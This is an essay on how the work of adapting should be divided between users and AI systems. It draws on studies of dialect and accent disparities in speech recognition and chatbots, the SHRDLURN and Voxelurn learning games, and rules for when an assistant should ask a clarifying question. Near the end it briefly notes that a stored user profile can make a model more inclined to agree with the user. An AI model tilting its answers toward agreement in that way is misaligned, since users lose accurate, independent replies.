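Suppose a user says "clear" to mean archive and an assistant takes it to mean delete. The user could start saying "archive", or the system could learn what this user means by "clear". Either change would fix the problem, so the choice depends on how much of a burden each one creates, who bears it, and what else the change affects. There are arguments for leaving the adapting to users, having systems do it, or dividing it between them in a way that users can see.

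### Leaving it to users

One argument for having users do the adapting is that people learn fast, sometimes from a single failure, while a developer may need thousands of examples to correct the same misreading. Another is that users keep more control if the system stays as it is, because wording that works today will work next month, and other people's habits can't change what it means. A fixed system also prevents both sides from changing at once and misunderstanding each other again.

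A fixed system can limit how much users gain from learning to work with it, as with the database that returned Michigan State for every "MSU". Users also learn slowly without useful feedback, and *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, a review of research on voice assistants and speech disorders, notes that the devices give little indication of why they failed to recognise someone's speech.

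The more serious objection is that making users do all the adapting is unfair, because the people a system understands least have to change the most. Many of them have to change the way they normally talk, which is a bigger demand than swapping one word for another.

### Who carries the burden now

Speech recognition has worked much better for some speakers than for others. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites Koenecke and colleagues' test of five commercial systems. The systems made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers.

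Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. Twenty-eight said they had changed how they spoke to get better results. Twenty said having to do so bothered them, and 16 found it frustrating. Five blamed the technology's errors on their own speech. The researchers had chosen people who thought the errors had to do with how they spoke, so 28 out of 30 is not an estimate for African American users in general. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) describes this kind of adjustment as emotional labour.

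In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington and colleagues (2022) had 30 Black older adults from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit ask a Google Home speaker health questions. When one participant asked whether there was any information on preventing diabetes, the device cut her off after "is there any information" and gave a general answer. Several participants compared talking to it with code-switching, or changing one's dialect to suit the listener. Some gave up on a question and asked about something else.

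Harrington and colleagues attribute many of the breakdowns to cultural background. But their study had no comparison group, and more than half of the participants had never used a stand-alone voice assistant. All but two participants struggled with the wake phrase, for example by saying "Google" instead of "Hey Google", a problem beginners with any accent would have. The participants' accounts of code-switching are better evidence of a dialect-specific burden.

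Typing removes the problem of accent but not of dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, 2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave worse answers to prompts in minoritised English dialects, especially if they also contained typos. Users may also have reasons to switch dialect besides being understood. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that all ten language models it tested associated African American English with more negative traits when the speaker was a potential roommate.

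Non-native speakers face a similar problem. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a language model to translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. The researchers rated fluency on several dimensions, such as vocabulary and spelling, each with four levels. A one-level increase on a dimension was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

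The learners were simulated, and another language model graded the answers, agreeing only moderately with human graders. Some of the less fluent prompts may also have contained less information, since one dimension was how well the writer developed their ideas. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the first reply, though a user could often get a better one by trying again. They consider having to try again a burden in itself, one that fluent speakers mostly avoid.

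### Making systems adapt

Those who want systems to adapt argue that people shouldn't have to change how they talk in order to use a product, particularly one whose designers never considered them. Harrington and colleagues take this view. A second argument is that it is more efficient for a developer to fix a problem once than for millions of users to each work around it.

There is good evidence that such fixes are possible. *TRIDENT* describes work by Madden and colleagues, who collected about 43 hours of Jamaican Patois. The speech recognition model Whisper had an error rate of 89% on it before training, and a smaller version trained on these recordings had 30%. By the researchers' formula, doubling the amount of speech cuts the error rate by about 17%, so halving the 30% rate would take roughly 13 times as much speech. Collecting that much would be expensive, but it would take far less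 work in total than every speaker of Patois learning to talk differently.

A system can adapt in ways its users don't want. It can understand a user's dialect without replying in it. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans, who favoured choosing when a model uses African American English. They tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in African American English in informal ones.

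Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, show how hard it is to get a model to adapt well to a user's dialect through training alone. They added examples that rewarded a small model for replying in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, to users who wrote that way. The examples had no clear effect until there were 60,000 of them, a third of the training data. By then the model was also using dialect with people who wrote standard English, and its replies to Singlish speakers contained up to nine times as many of the trained features as the speakers' own messages. A model trained on a revised set of examples, which also penalised overusing dialect, did not impose it on users of standard English.

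Leaving models as they are also favours some varieties of English over others. Kou and colleagues examined ten families of open models and found that almost all replies were in standard English by the end of training. But after adjusting for how likely each reply already was, they found that preference training in every family had favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching their African American English or Singlish. Without the adjustment, one family showed the reverse. The models could still use other varieties. When asked to use African American English, one produced its features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with 1% by default.

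Replying in standard English may be fine when someone asks for tax advice, but changing their own words to standard English is a bigger problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes" and a choice of endings. Five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Black users of writing tools described frustration and self-doubt when the software marked their dialect as wrong.

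### A computer that starts with no language

*Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) describes SHRDLURN, a game in which the system does nearly all the learning. The computer can add and remove coloured blocks but starts with no vocabulary. The player types a command in any language, real or invented. The computer lists the possible results, with its best guess at the top, and the player scrolls down to the intended one. The program then strengthens the links between parts of the command and parts of the action, such as "red" and picking out red blocks.

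In a game studied by Wang, Liang and Manning, 100 people each completed 50 tasks, typing 10,223 commands in total. One played in Polish and five made up their own languages, but many players adapted to the computer. One player who had used both "remove" and "discard" settled on "remove". Another shortened "Remove the red ones" to "Remove red". A third used "the" in each of the first 20 commands and never in the last 75. The researchers give these as examples and don't report how common each change was.

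The computer accepted any words but learned some ways of using them better than others. It treated whatever stood between two spaces as a word, so someone who typed "orangeonorangerightmost" had to scroll a lot to find the right result. Players who gave coordinates or described the finished arrangement also did badly, because the program represented everything as adding or removing blocks. Twenty-two players never taught it a language. They typed things like "how are you" and relied on scrolling, going past an average of 21.6 positions per command, compared with 7.4 for everyone else.

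A more sophisticated version of the program was designed on the assumption that players are consistent. After learning "remove red" from one example, the basic version gives "remove cyan" a 60% chance of meaning "remove the red blocks" and only a 20% chance of meaning "remove the cyan blocks", because it has linked the word "remove" with red. The other version also compares the command with others the player could have typed. For removing red, "remove red" scores 80%, so "remove cyan" gets 0.6/(0.8 + 0.6), or 43%. For removing cyan, "remove red" scores only 10%, so "remove cyan" gets 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2), or 67%. After the program rescales the scores across all possible actions, "remove cyan" has a 38% chance of meaning cyan and a 24% chance of meaning red.

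This raised the share of correct first guesses from 48.6% to 52.8% for the ten best players, but only from 33.3% to 33.8% for all 100. Like the robot designed for people who teach it, the program did better only with people who behaved as its designers had assumed. A system that learns from its users therefore still works better for those whose behavior suits the way it learns.

#### Letting users define the words

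Voxelurn, the successor to SHRDLURN, required more work from users, but in a way they could see and control. *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) introduced the system, in which people build 3D structures out of small cubes. Voxelurn starts with a simple programming language. If a user types something it can't interpret, it prompts them for a definition in terms it can already interpret. For example, someone could define "add brown top 3 times" as "repeat 3 [add brown top]", use that to define a tree trunk, and use the trunk to define a palm tree. All users share the definitions.

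Over three days, 42 people built 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions. The program started with fewer than 100 grammar rules and derived 2,817 more from the definitions. Of the last 10,000 commands that users accepted, 85.9% relied on the new rules.

That figure doesn't mean that people were speaking naturally. Some definitions were whole phrases, but others were codes such as "l" for "select left", which suit practised users but would baffle newcomers. The participants had also passed a test that required them to learn some of the original language, so people who found it too hard never took part. Wang, Ginn and colleagues compare them to the early users of a real product, whose effort makes the product easier for later users.

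They also found that the system needed a fixed part, so they stopped users from redefining the original commands. Before that, "red" had come to mean many different colours, and the confusion had spread to every definition that used it. The protected commands also gave users something to fall back on when a newer phrase failed.

### Sharing the work where users can see it

The argument for users and AI systems sharing the work of adapting is that each knows something the other doesn't, and that some improvements need both to change. Visibility matters because users can't correct or plan around changes they don't know about, as when a system rewrites their prompts for an image generator without telling them.

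Users and AI systems can share the work of adapting through definitions, as in Voxelurn, or through clarifying questions, which are more familiar. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when a table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Models often pick one reading and answer, though one short question would settle which year the person meant.

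Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, measured how often users and assistants clarify or correct what was said in real conversations. (*Grounding* is how partners establish that they understand each other.) In logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, the assistant asked for or offered clarification in 2% of its turns, compared with 6% for users. Users corrected the assistant in 18% of their turns. In a third set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, users made corrections in only 3% of their turns.

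Surprisingly, the people playing the assistant clarified about as often as the models, roughly 2% of the time. The two groups differed more in how often they asked follow-up questions, which seek further details once the basic request is clear. Users asked about 16 times as many as the models, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues caution that the tasks differed, so some of the gap may come from what people were asking for.

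Early repair may matter because trouble tends to continue. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of users' turns at the start were corrections or restatements, compared with 30% of turns just after another correction or restatement. A difficult request could cause both failures, so the first did not necessarily cause the second.

Shaikh and colleagues then selected 1,740 opening requests to test whether models ask when they should. Models from 2024 and early 2025 refrained from asking in 96% of the cases that needed no question, but took the right initiative in only 2% of the rest. The researchers trained another model to predict trouble from the request alone and used it to decide when a small Llama model should ask. The Llama model's overall score rose to 54%, against an average of 23% for models without this help. However, the researchers had selected the test requests with a similar predictor, which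 probably made the method look more effective than it would be in ordinary use.

#### Asking early enough

When an agent works through many steps, it can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed details from agents' instructions and supplied them at set points during the task. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 40% without the missing detail and 80% with full instructions. It was 78% when the detail was supplied a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths and 39% at seven-tenths. Details about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

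When models could choose whether to ask for clarification, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked 43% of the way through a session and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, which is late to clarify a goal. Newer models may have better timing.

#### Showing the interpretation first

A system can also show what it is about to do. One of Mengesha and colleagues' participants, whose phone had called the wrong person, wanted it to say the name aloud as a final check before calling. Checking a stated action takes users less effort than answering an open question, and it works even when they don't realise that their request was ambiguous.

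But a correct result can hide a wrong interpretation. In SHRDLURN, the leftmost stack may also be the only red one. If a player types "remove red" and accepts the result, the program has no way to determine whether "red" refers to the colour or the position. If it guesses wrong, a later command will expose the mistake, unless the red stack is always the leftmost. An assistant could avoid this problem by showing its rule along with the result, for example "archiving everything older than 30 days". This only works if users read the rule, and people who approve many requests may stop reading.

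### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the chance that the system's best reading is wrong, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and *k* the cost of asking. If the user's answer settles the matter, the system should ask when

$$pC>k,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{k}{C}$$

This is a simple case of the rule in Dong, Hu and colleagues' *Value of Information* (2026), under which an agent asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden on the user. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, though the researchers themselves set how much burden a question counted for. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people reason similarly, with uncertainty mattering most when mistakes have serious consequences.

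Suppose a user asks an assistant to "clear" last month's email. A wrong guess takes ten minutes to fix and a question takes half a minute, so the assistant should ask when the chance of a misreading is above 5%. At first it has no idea how often this user means "archive". If she has meant "archive" all *n* times so far, a standard estimate of the chance that she means something else next time is 1/(*n* + 2).

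| Earlier uses, all meaning "archive" | Chance that "archive" is wrong | Expected cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 minutes | Ask |
| 3 | 20% | 2 minutes | Ask |
| 8 | 10% | 1 minute | Ask |
| 18 | 5% | 30 seconds | Either |
| 38 | 2.5% | 15 seconds | Act |

Here the threshold stays at 5% while the chance of a misreading falls below it. Shared history can also move the threshold. If a six-second "Archive again?" is now enough, the threshold drops to 1%, and it is worth checking for longer. If the user has become so tired of the question that it bothers her as much as losing a minute, the threshold rises to 10%. It also rises if several agents compete for her attention, a situation that *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines. The stakes matter even more. If "clear" had always meant delete permanently and a mistake would set her back 200 minutes, the assistant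 should keep asking until it had seen 398 consistent uses.

Users' answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, proves that the threshold for asking then rises by the error rate of the answers. If the user clicks the wrong option 2% of the time, the threshold rises from 5% to 7%, and the assistant should stop asking after 13 uses instead of 18.

The user could save them both the trouble by defining the word, as in Voxelurn. Suppose she takes a minute to write "by clear I mean archive", and this leaves a 1% chance of a misreading. Misreadings then take up an average of six seconds per later request, compared with half a minute for a question, so the definition saves time overall by the third request.

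#### Do questions add to the burden?

One objection to sharing the work is that the people a system misreads most will also have to answer the most questions. Suppose a system misreads one speaker 30% of the time and another 4% of the time, and that, as before, a mistake takes up ten minutes and a question 30 seconds. If the system never asks, the first speaker loses an average of three minutes per request and the second loses 24 seconds. If it follows the rule, it asks only the first speaker, who then loses 30 seconds per request. She has to answer all the questions, but the difference between the two speakers' lost time falls from 156 seconds per request to six.

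Even if the system mishears one in ten of her answers, she loses only a minute and a half, half of what she lost before. The main difficulty is making the system's confidence reflect the fact that it misreads her 30% of the time. If it is as confident about her speech as about everyone else's, it won't ask. Developers would need to check both its accuracy and its confidence separately for different dialects and accents.

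### Remembering one user or changing the system for everyone

In the email example, the assistant needs to remember earlier uses of "clear", and a separate memory for each user lets it do so without changing how it interprets the word for anyone else. Retraining on everyone's requests would tend to favour the larger group, as with rare requests to Alexa.

SHRDLURN kept a separate language for each player, so everyone started from nothing. Voxelurn's users shared a language, but the program learned whose definitions each user tended to accept and ranked the possible readings accordingly. New users could benefit from what others had taught it without adopting all of their habits. In Dong and colleagues' flight task, the agent saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and could also ask about preferences before predicting the next choice.

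Memory can preserve a mistake or an outdated preference, and a profile of the user can make a model more inclined to agree with them. Memory would also be a poor way to deal with dialect, because the burden would still fall on the speakers. Each speaker of Jamaican Patois, for example, would have to teach each assistant separately. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that speakers of Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole may find that a system doesn't support their language at all. In that case, memory wouldn't help.

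It makes sense for developers to teach the shared model the language that whole communities use, and to use memory for what one person means by phrases like "clear" or "the usual format". Users should be able to see and change what the memory holds. Memory should also hold the user's choice about whether the assistant replies in African American English, so that the assistant doesn't guess from how they write.
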